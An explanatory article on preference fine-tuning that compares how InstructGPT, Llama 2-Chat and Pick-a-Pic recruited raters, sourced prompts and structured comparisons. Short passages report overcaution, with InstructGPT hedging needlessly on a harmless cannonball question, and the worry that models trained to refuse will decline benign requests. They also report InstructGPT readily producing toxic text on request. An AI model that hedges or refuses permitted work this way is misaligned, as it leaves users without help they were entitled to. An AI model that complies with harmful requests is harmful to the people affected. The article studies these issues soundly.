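# Fine-tuning language and image models on human preferences: InstructGPT, Llama 2-Chat and Pick-a-Pic compared

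## What preference fine-tuning is, and the three projects compared

Preference fine-tuning trains a generative model to produce more of the kinds of outputs people prefer. People compare two or more outputs for the same request and choose between them, and developers use those choices to train the model further. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) credit this kind of training with much of the usability and safety of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

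Three projects from 2022 and 2023 documented their work on human preferences in unusual detail. InstructGPT, from OpenAI, and Llama 2-Chat, from Meta, are language models that went through the whole process of preference fine-tuning, but neither company released its preference data. Pick-a-Pic, from researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stability AI, is a public dataset of people's choices between computer-generated images. The team also released PickScore, a program that predicts such choices. They did not fine-tune an image generator, but other researchers later used the dataset to do so.

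### Why a pretrained model does not simply do what users ask

A large language model starts with pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining made GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which InstructGPT descends, able to continue almost any passage, but that is different from answering a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, gives an example. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 produced similar prompts about gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable guess about a web page, where such a line could easily appear in a list of similar lines, but it doesn't give the user the explanation they asked for. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*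 (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, contrasted next-word prediction with "safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

Making a model larger does not solve the problem. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Prompting does help. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the better text was used in the tests. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time without this text and 71% of the time with it. So GPT-3 could already do part of what users wanted, but it was hard to get it to do so. OpenAI drew the same conclusion because fine-tuning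 took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new.

A program can check a model's answers on some tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but no one has a formula for a good bedtime story. Ouyang and colleagues tested how far training on easily scored tasks goes by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. One explanation they offer is that such collections favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, like classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison slightly favoured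 InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, though that source was people using the product.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a popular formula for evaluating image generators, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompt. To test it against human preferences, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, took 100 ordinary photo captions, generated an image for each with nine different generator settings, and had people rank the results. The correlation between the human and FID rankings of the nine settings was −0.900, so the settings people liked best tended to score worst. *Pick-a-Pic* suggests that the cause may be a setting called the guidance scale, which at high values gives vivid images that people enjoy but that look less like everyday photographs. The exact figure deserves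 little weight, because there were only nine settings and the judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, but a strong negative correlation is still a bad sign for a formula that researchers were using as their main measure.

People can often say which of two stories or pictures is better without being able to say why. The language projects also had people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. But when Touvron and colleagues at Meta checked 180 examples by hand, they found that their partly trained model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, so they decided to put more of their annotation effort into comparisons.

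### One text prompt and one image prompt, from start to finish

Suppose OpenAI uses the moon-landing prompt in training. A rater, in this case a paid contractor, first writes the kind of answer a user would want. OpenAI gathers thousands of such examples and continues GPT-3's training on them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by good answers. After this training, it responds to the moon-landing prompt by writing about the moon.

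The SFT model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. OpenAI samples several answers about the moon landing, and a rater ranks them. A preference pair consists of the prompt, two of those answers, and a record of which one the rater ranked higher. OpenAI uses many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the other one. The trained reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

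The last stage uses the reward model to train the SFT model, which is now called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that chooses actions; here it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The policy produces an answer about the moon landing, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the probabilities towards answers that score higher. This process repeats with other prompts. The whole method, from comparisons through reward model to policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters take no part in the last stage, so the policy learns from predictions of what they would have chosen, including any mistakes in those predictions. Developers can go back to the raters with answers from the improved policy and run the later stages again, as Meta did through five successive versions.

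One image prompt in the Pick-a-Pic collection is "A panda bear as a mad scientist". When a user types it into the team's web application, a diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, write the finished image as a function of the prompt and the initial noise. Changing the noise produces a different panda from the same prompt, so a single prompt can supply any number of candidates for comparison.

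The user sees two images of a panda and clicks on the better one, or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again, continuing until they lose interest in the prompt. Each choice gives one preference pair. Nobody draws a panda for the generator to copy, so this process has no counterpart to the contractor's written answer. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on these pairs. PickScore is a reward model for images, which they call a scoring function, and it takes a prompt and an image and returns a number.

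Unlike OpenAI and Meta, Kirstain and colleagues did not fine-tune the generator. They made 100 images for a prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore. This gives the user a better image, but the generator doesn't improve, so the next request needs another 100 images. They listed changing the generator's parameters to produce better images among the opportunities for others. One team that took this up built Diffusion-DPO, which trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

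### Where the method came from

Learning from human preferences predates all three projects. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to Christiano and colleagues (2017), who used it to train simple simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models for two narrow tasks, continuing a text in a given style and summarising. InstructGPT follows their method closely, and the teams overlap. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, and Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu, the first two authors listed on the InstructGPT paper, had worked on the 2020 summarisation study. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to a wider range of tasks. Customers sent OpenAI requests for stories, advice, rewrites and much else, and one reward model had to score responses to all of them. OpenAI says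 InstructGPT was also the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

### Who made what, and what outsiders received

| | InstructGPT | Llama 2-Chat | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Fine-tuned language models | Fine-tuned language models | Preference dataset with a scoring function |
| Makers | OpenAI | Meta | Tel Aviv University, Stability AI |
| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 |
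| Starting model | GPT-3 | Llama 2 | CLIP-H (for PickScore) |
| Open to outsiders | Use through OpenAI's paid service | The models themselves | The dataset and PickScore |
| Preference data | Private | Private | Public |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Customers used the models through the company's API, an interface that lets outside programs send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI tested early versions there for more than a year before making InstructGPT the default in January 2022. It trained the customers' models on the same human feedback as the paper's models, but by a slightly different method that it promised to describe later. The paper's results therefore apply only approximately to the product. Ouyang and colleagues published samples of the models' output on public test tasks.

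Meta went further, announcing Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 as free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Meta, 2023). Anyone who accepted the terms could download Llama 2-Chat with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, along with the pretrained Llama 2 models, and so could try the same prompt on a model before and after fine-tuning. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because it had not had time for enough red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output). Meta did not release its own preference comparisons. This was a little one-sided, since Touvron and colleagues had used public preference datasets, from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, to begin training their reward models, and kept some of them in the training mix to the end.

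Kirstain and colleagues observed that companies could gather preferences from the users of their image generators, but researchers elsewhere had no access to the results. They built a free application, asked its users for consent to publish their choices, and released the data as Pick-a-Pic. v1 had over half a million examples, and v2 had more than a million. The images came from several existing generators, including variants of Stable Diffusion. The team fine-tuned PickScore from CLIP-H, a network that measures how well a caption fits a picture. They presented *Pick-a-Pic* at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2023.

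What outsiders can check depends on whether a project releases a model or a dataset. Anyone who downloads Llama 2-Chat can study how it behaves, but has only Meta's description of the ratings and cannot see which answers the raters rejected or how often they chose carelessly. Outsiders could use InstructGPT only through OpenAI's service. Pick-a-Pic includes the individual choices, so anyone can read them, train a new scoring function or image generator on them, and see whether the outcome changes. But a dataset has no behavior to study, and whether Pick-a-Pic makes image generators better depends on who trains which generator on it, and how.

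### Where the three stand in late 2026

InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat have been replaced several times over by their makers' newer models, but their methods still serve as templates. InstructGPT's reward model soon influenced the other two projects, as Touvron and colleagues and Kirstain and colleagues both modelled the training of their scoring networks on it. Researchers still use Pick-a-Pic directly. The method in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses v1 as training data, and Bai and colleagues took 50,000 images from v1 to build scoring functions fitted to individual users. The experiments in *FestDPO* (2026) use v2. Diffusion-DPO was also trained on v2, according to *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025), and has become a standard baseline for new methods, for instance in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for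 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which also uses Pick-a-Pic prompts for testing. However, *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) puts the image quality in v2 somewhere between that of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, two generators from 2022 and 2023, so choices between these images are probably less useful for training generators that no longer make the same mistakes.

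The v1 data should be easy to get. On 17 November 2025, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* offered the full set as a download of about 200 gigabytes under the permissive MIT licence. It also offered a much smaller edition with web addresses in place of the pictures, which is only useful while the pictures stay online. Researchers used v2 in 2026, so working copies exist, but the original public download may no longer work.

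## Choosing the raters and collecting the prompts

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on particular people's choices between outputs for particular prompts, so a developer shapes the model by choosing the raters and the sources of the prompts. OpenAI hired a small team of raters and worked closely with them, Meta bought annotation from outside companies, and Pick-a-Pic collected preferences from the public.

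### Recruiting and screening

OpenAI found about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. InstructGPT's raters would see requests of every kind, some of them violent, sexual or political, and OpenAI wanted people who would notice when an answer could hurt someone. Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria:

1. Candidates marked the sensitive items in a set of prompts and answers, and the researchers compared the marks with their own.
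2. Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the result with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used the fourth question to put together a team that covered many groups. The researchers made the final selection by judgment, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own answers on each of the first two tests and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third.

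Meta hired annotators through vendors to make more than a million comparisons. Touvron and colleagues describe the four tests used to select them. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates needed 90% on its first part to continue. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking and writing answers, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to match the Meta team's answers on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average grade above 4. Content managers then reviewed the annotators' work, corrected small language errors and rejected anything that needed major changes.

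Even so, Meta found that annotations from different vendors and platforms could lead to markedly different model performance. It's hard to learn much from this finding, because the account of the annotation process gives exact pass marks but not the number of annotators, their ages or their countries.

Kirstain and colleagues recruited raters without testing them, by advertising their application on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team monitored the activity logs and banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the application at once, or judged images too quickly to have looked at them. It also capped each user at 1,000 interactions and raised the cap over time. Altogether, 6,394 users made 968,965 choices, an average of about 150 each. These rules removed careless and abusive users but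 did not balance the mix of remaining users, who were people who followed image generation on social media in 2023 and liked it enough to keep using the application.

Both companies screened raters partly for agreement with their own staff. This removes careless candidates, but it also removes those who rank answers differently for a good reason, so the raters who passed probably share more of the researchers' taste than a random group would. As a partial check, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test and kept their judgments out of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. That is good evidence that the screening did not create InstructGPT's advantage, but the gap between those two models was wide, so the check is weaker evidence about close calls, where differences in taste matter most.

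OpenAI deliberately kept its team small. The contractors worked full time and asked about difficult cases in a shared chat room, which would be harder with a thousand people. But they ranked answers to about 33,000 training prompts, an average of roughly 800 per person, and to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by just one contractor each. An individual's habits can therefore noticeably affect the data.

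### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on the requests its customers would make of a model that follows instructions. But GPT-3's customers seldom wrote plain instructions, because GPT-3 didn't follow them well, so OpenAI started by having its contractors write prompts. Some were tasks the contractors made up. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets marked positive or negative. The contractors based the rest on what people had said they wanted to do with the model when they applied for access. A separate contractor first rewrote those applications as vague tasks, so that nobody could recognise the applicants.

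OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and released it in early 2021 in the Playground, a web page where customers could try out models. From then on it could collect customers' prompts there. An alert told users, each time they switched to an InstructGPT model, that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products, where consent would have been harder to get. The three training stages ended up with very different mixtures:

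| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

OpenAI trained the SFT model mainly on tasks that contractors invented. There were fewer distinct instructions than training examples, because OpenAI made several examples from one instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. Customers' requests were most of the data only from the reward model onwards.

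Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one user (their appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organisation). The limit prevented one busy customer with a single product from supplying a large part of the data. They also divided the data by user, so that no one's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set. The test therefore measures how InstructGPT handles requests from new customers. If one person's prompts had been in both sets, a good score could have come partly from familiarity with that person's habits.

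Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers to it. Touvron and colleagues used this simple choice, rather than a more elaborate judgment, mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts. For the safety comparisons, annotators tried to write prompts that would provoke a bad answer. Meta used no data from users of its products, so it avoided the question of consent that OpenAI had to handle with alerts, but this also meant that all the prompts were written on request by paid annotators.

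Invented prompts can differ a lot from real ones. In OpenAI's SFT data, the median contractor prompt was 324 tokens long, while the median customer prompt was 67. Much of this gap probably comes from the worked examples that OpenAI asked contractors to write, so it would be wrong to expect the same gap at Meta. The gap still illustrates how strongly the instructions given to prompt writers affect what they write.

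Pick-a-Pic users typed whatever they wanted to see. Kirstain and colleagues contrast these prompts with the photo captions in MS-COCO, which researchers usually used to test image generators. Those captions describe everyday scenes from amateur photographs, but people mostly use image generators to make pictures that couldn't be photographed. The prompts cover a narrow range of interests because they reflect what a few thousand enthusiasts found fun. The team also removed prompts containing phrases from a list of unsuitable terms, so the data is less useful for teaching models about such requests.

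### Judging another person's request

OpenAI's realistic examples of customers' prompts include "start with where". The writer might have wanted a sentence beginning with "where", a list of questions or the opening of a story, and a contractor ranking four answers to this prompt cannot ask which the writer meant. OpenAI told its contractors to infer the user's intention and to skip the prompt if it was very unclear. The contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

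Skipping a prompt keeps bad guesses out of the data, but it also leaves the reward model with few judgments about the prompts where a good answer is hardest to define. Contractors who do guess will usually choose the most ordinary reading, so their judgments won't reflect the preferences of a customer who meant something unusual. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may interpret a prompt differently from what the user intended.

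A rater who doesn't know the purpose of a request also struggles to judge harm. OpenAI at first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Abusive sentences are harmful in a customer-service chat, but they could be useful to someone training a filter for abuse. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones that contractors could answer from the text alone, such as whether it had violent content or denigrated a protected group.

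Meta's annotators knew what they meant by their prompts, but most presumably didn't need the answers. Someone who invents a request for a dinner recipe can judge whether the recipe is clear and fits the request, but they are less likely to notice that it takes three hours, because they won't cook it.

Pick-a-Pic users knew what they had in mind and wanted the result, which Kirstain and colleagues regard as a main strength of the dataset. When human experts judged images for other people's prompts, they matched the users' choices only 68% of the time, slightly less often than PickScore did. Kirstain and colleagues attribute this to missing context, since users often write prompts that leave out part of what they have in mind. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate missing context from differences in taste. The experts, again the researchers' friends and colleagues, might have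 disagreed with the users even after hearing what each user wanted. Quality control is also harder when only the user knows what they wanted, because a second rater can't tell a careless click from an unusual preference.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

OpenAI sent its contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or over. Half were men and 44% women. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%. Almost nine in ten had a university degree. With so few respondents, 22% means about four people, and the half of the team that didn't reply may have been different. Still, few technical papers of the time described their raters at all, and the survey is enough to show that InstructGPT didn't learn the preferences of humanity in general. The data was also almost entirely in English. An automatic classifier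 put the share at about 96%, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect it was really 99% or more.

By the researchers' own account, InstructGPT was aligned to the preferences of several groups. Contractors made the choices as paid work, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases, so their preferences, and indirectly OpenAI's, also influenced the model. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because the instructions told contractors to reward epistemic humility, or admitting what one doesn't know. For example, when someone asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

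OpenAI's customers influenced the model through their prompts, but their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company may want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily good for the users. The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees and so leaned towards the employees' networks.

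Ouyang and colleagues claim to have shown that the method can align a model with a specific group for a specific purpose, but not that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They add that no single model could suit everyone and that the average preference may be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority, they suggest giving more weight to raters from that minority.

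### How much the answer depends on who is asked

The choice of raters and prompts would matter little if people everywhere preferred the same answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* with 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Two of the samples roughly matched the populations of Britain and the United States on age, ethnicity and gender, and separate recruitment in 33 other countries kept Europe and North America from dominating the rest. Participants described their background and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. For each opening message, they saw up to four answers from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Like Pick-a-Pic users, they judged responses to their own prompts, but the researchers also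 knew their backgrounds and values.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models from the conversations of 1,246 participants. Compared with the overall ranking, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. People also talk to models about different things, which could make one model look better in one region. To account for this, the researchers searched for near-identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked. The participants still differed in their preferences.

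The topic of conversation also affected how the models ranked. Participants held some conversations about whatever they liked, some about their values and some about controversial matters. Zephyr did well on controversial topics and poorly in the free conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite. So a developer could change which model ranks highest by giving the same raters different topics.

In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues simulated giving everyone the model that a group of participants rated highest, then calculated how well it suited the rest of the population. Small groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. When the group contained only men from the American sample, its choice tended to be worse for the population as a whole. The choice of 100 white Americans gave slightly higher average satisfaction than that of a representative group of 100, but left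 non-white Americans worse off. This is a strong reason not to judge a choice of raters by average satisfaction alone. No model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular one among Americans had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice from a set of up to four.

All PRISM participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language, with four answers to choose from. For most prompts, the researchers generated three of the answers with a model and selected them by hand to differ along one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and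 religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

Most people scored near the middle of both scales, but every country had a substantial share of people in each corner. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores. This figure should be read with caution because the main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the fourth answer, an ordinary reply from a Llama model, and because answers selected to express opposite values may bring out differences that people would seldom notice in daily use. Still, the variation within each country makes it hard to fix the data by adding a few raters from each one.

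Recruiting varied raters isn't enough, because they can only choose among the answers they are shown. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that speaks to their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, a rater who would prefer a religious one has no way to show it. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling produced at least one traditional answer in a set of four only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers together that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. When they tried to train models towards each set of values, the answers in PRISM worked poorly despite its varied raters, and answers written together worked much better. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

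The volunteer approach has continued with public funding. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service that collects prompts and preferences from users, mostly in French. Its makers want to add other European languages that existing datasets neglect, with tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each. They may also let users state how familiar they are with AI, which would provide a little of the information about users' backgrounds that Pick-a-Pic's examples lack entirely.

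### Experts, AI raters and hidden chatbots

A representative sample of raters helps when people differ in taste, but not when one answer is wrong and most raters can't tell. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip comparisons for which they lacked the expertise, although some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. If raters skip the difficult prompts, the reward model gets no training data on them, but if they guess, it learns to give high scores to answers that convince people who don't know the subject.

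The case for hiring experts gets stronger as people use models for harder work. A mathematician can find an error in a proof that a general rater would rate highly. But experts are expensive and scarce, and a team of specialists is even less like the general public than InstructGPT's highly educated contractors. A doctor can say whether a dose is right, but has no special authority to decide how bluntly a chatbot should speak to a frightened patient. It seems sensible to have experts judge correctness and a broader group judge tone and values, although many answers require both kinds of judgment.

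A language model can also do the choosing. AI raters are cheap and fast, and on some data they agree well with people. *TaP* (2025), which presents an automatic system for generating preference data, compared human and AI raters on 300 random samples. Many human-AI pairs agreed about 80% of the time or more, and the highest rate was 90.33%. The AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among the human raters.

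High agreement partly reflects how easy the comparisons are. When Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two Llama 2-Chat answers, it matched Meta's annotators only 58.6% of the time on helpfulness, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and the comparisons were hard, since even the reward model Meta had trained on such choices reached only 63.2%. A developer can't assume that an agreement rate from one dataset will hold on another.

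Agreement among AI raters is also less reassuring than it looks, because models with similar training may share blind spots. Zhang and colleagues found a narrow range of values in 21 models' answers, which makes this a serious worry. But a model might recognise a good answer that it would rarely write. When the researchers told GPT-4o which value to look for and asked which of two answers expressed it better, it was right 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and the scale. An AI rater can therefore apply values it does not express by default, if told to.

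That makes the person who writes the instructions very powerful. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) objects that synthetic alignment data moves important decisions from the people who contributed preferences to the AI judge and whoever prompts it. OpenAI's researchers had similar power over their contractors, but 40 people can misread an instruction, argue about it in a chat room or quietly disagree, while an AI rater applies it a million times. This is an advantage if the instruction is good, but it also makes it important to check the AI rater against people from different groups. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM for this.

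Some of the data that companies buy as human work may come from AI. A paid rater who secretly lets a chatbot write the answers or make the choices can finish sooner and earn more per hour. OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper months before ChatGPT appeared, but Meta was collecting data until July 2023, by which time anyone could use a chatbot for free. Meta's quality reviewers checked that written answers fitted the conversation, followed the instructions, had no language errors and broke no safety rules. A good chatbot answer would pass all these checks. Meta also found that model answers were often as good as handwritten ones, so quality alone probably would not expose a cheating annotator.

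Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from using language models to write their survey responses, which is worth doing but relies on honesty. Screening raters for agreement could make chatbot use more common. If AI raters agree with each other more than people do, as in *TaP*, a company that keeps the raters who agree most will tend to keep the ones who use chatbots. An unusually high agreement rate can therefore be a sign of chatbot use, although easy comparisons also produce one.

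Raters secretly using AI is worse than a developer openly using AI raters, because the developer doesn't know which model made the choices or what instructions it had, and so cannot test it. It also defeats the purpose of paying a varied group of people if many of them pass the question to the same few chatbots. Letting raters use AI openly can help them check facts or understand a difficult answer, and the developer can then record when they did so. Pick-a-Pic's volunteers had much less reason to cheat, because they were unpaid and wanted the picture.

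## Asking for the comparison and measuring agreement

A developer can ask the rater for a full ranking, a single choice, or a choice with a grade. The format determines how many preference pairs a rater produces in an hour and how much those pairs repeat one another. The instructions also affect the choice, because a rater who puts honesty first will often choose a different answer from one who puts helpfulness first. Even with the same task and instructions, OpenAI's raters disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. Some such disagreements are mistakes, and others arise because people want different things.

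### Ranking, choosing and grading

An InstructGPT contractor saw a prompt with four to nine answers. The contractor first rated the answers one at a time, giving each an overall score from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model.

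A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The contractor reads the prompt only once, and OpenAI chose the format to collect comparisons faster. But many of the pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so in a strict ranking of nine answers the 8 comparisons between neighbours settle the other 28. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, about as many as 18.5 yes-or-no choices have outcomes, so the ranking contains at most about half as much information as 36 separate choices could.

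A single mistake can also affect many pairs. If a contractor misreads the best of nine answers and ranks it last, 8 of the 36 pairs are wrong, and if they misunderstand the prompt, most of the pairs could be wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this dependence between pairs made the reward model overfit in a single pass, meaning it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

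Meta's annotators compared only two answers at a time, from two different variants of the model, with varying amounts of randomness to make the answers less alike. They had to choose one and grade it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). An annotator who reads 36 answers could rank four sets of nine, which gives 144 pairs from 4 prompts, or make 18 of Meta's choices, which gives 18 pairs from 18 prompts. Meta's format yields fewer pairs, but they cover more kinds of request and don't share answers.

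Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other more often when the answers were clearly different. Their helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotator 80.7% of the time when the annotator graded it "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when the grade was "negligibly better". The model therefore predicted choices between nearly equal answers only slightly better than chance. Grades let developers give these choices less influence in training, which they couldn't do if annotators recorded only which answer they preferred, because every choice would look equally certain.

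Kirstain and colleagues tried three formats for Pick-a-Pic: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. They chose the last, which did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters. They kept the ties in the training data as examples where both images should get the same score.

Because the winning image stays on the screen, consecutive pairs share an image. A user who makes 15 choices for one prompt, with no ties, sees 16 images, while 15 separate pairs would need 30. The later choices also become more predictable. Suppose the user has a fixed order of preference and the images appear in random order of quality. The image on the screen is always the best so far, so the second image has a one-in-two chance of winning, but the tenth has only a one-in-ten chance. Most of the later pairs record the same favourite beating a new image, and they reveal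 little about how the user would rank the rejected images. If the favourite has an irrelevant quirk, the data will contain many pairs in which the image with that quirk was preferred.

Kirstain and colleagues reduced this problem by giving less weight in training to each example from a prompt that had many. For validation and testing, they took one example from each of 1,000 prompts, all by different users. The format's advantage is that it keeps users interested, because the picture steadily improves as they keep choosing.

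### How many comparisons each project had

| | InstructGPT | Llama 2-Chat | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank 4 to 9 answers | Choose one of two and grade the preference | Choose one of two, or a tie |
| Ties | Encouraged, then dropped | Replaced by an "unsure" grade | Kept |
| Training prompts | 33,207 | Up to one per comparison | 37,523 |
| Preference pairs | Roughly 199,000 to 1,195,000 | 1,418,091 | 583,747 |

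OpenAI published the number of prompts but not the number of pairs. With 6 to 36 pairs for each of 33,207 prompts, the total lies between 199,242 and 1,195,452, though dropped ties could put it slightly below the lower figure. According to the paper's appendix, there are an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts, which suggests about 330,000, the number that five answers per prompt would give. Measured by the information the rankings can contain, the whole dataset is worth at most between 152,000 and 613,000 separate yes-or-no choices.

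The Pick-a-Pic training set is similar in shape, with slightly more prompts and an average of nearly 16 pairs for each. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on an earlier version of the data, with many unsuitable images filtered out. The full set of 968,965 choices is about two thirds larger than the one they used.

Meta's total is the largest, and more than half of it came in the last four weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the fourteenth, as Meta added annotators and they got faster. By then Llama 2-Chat had improved, and annotators often had to choose between two good answers. The share of "negligibly better" grades rose steeply over the weeks, while the share of "significantly better" fell. Meta had also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, which probably made the later choices even harder.

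Comparisons collected late usually carried less information than early ones, but Meta still needed them. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the training data. A hundred thousand easy choices between an early model's answers would not have helped much in judging the final one. OpenAI relied more on early material. Most of its comparisons were between answers from SFT models, and only some involved answers from models trained with PPO.

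### What the instructions asked for

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a customer asked for an advertisement claiming that a vitamin cures flu, contractors following the training instructions should rank the most persuasive advertisement first, while those following the evaluation instructions should usually rank an answer that avoids the false claim above it.

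Ouyang and colleagues admit that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But training for them would have required deciding when the model should refuse, and the right threshold depends on the customer's product. A model that learned to refuse might also turn down harmless requests. They left those decisions for later, so the model usually followed harmful instructions too. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. They call this tendency to comply perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

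Under an exception in the evaluation instructions, contractors were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The rules are sensible, but two careful people can draw the line between "slightly" and "much" in different places. OpenAI also revised its instructions as the project went on, so contractors labelled different parts of the data under different rules.

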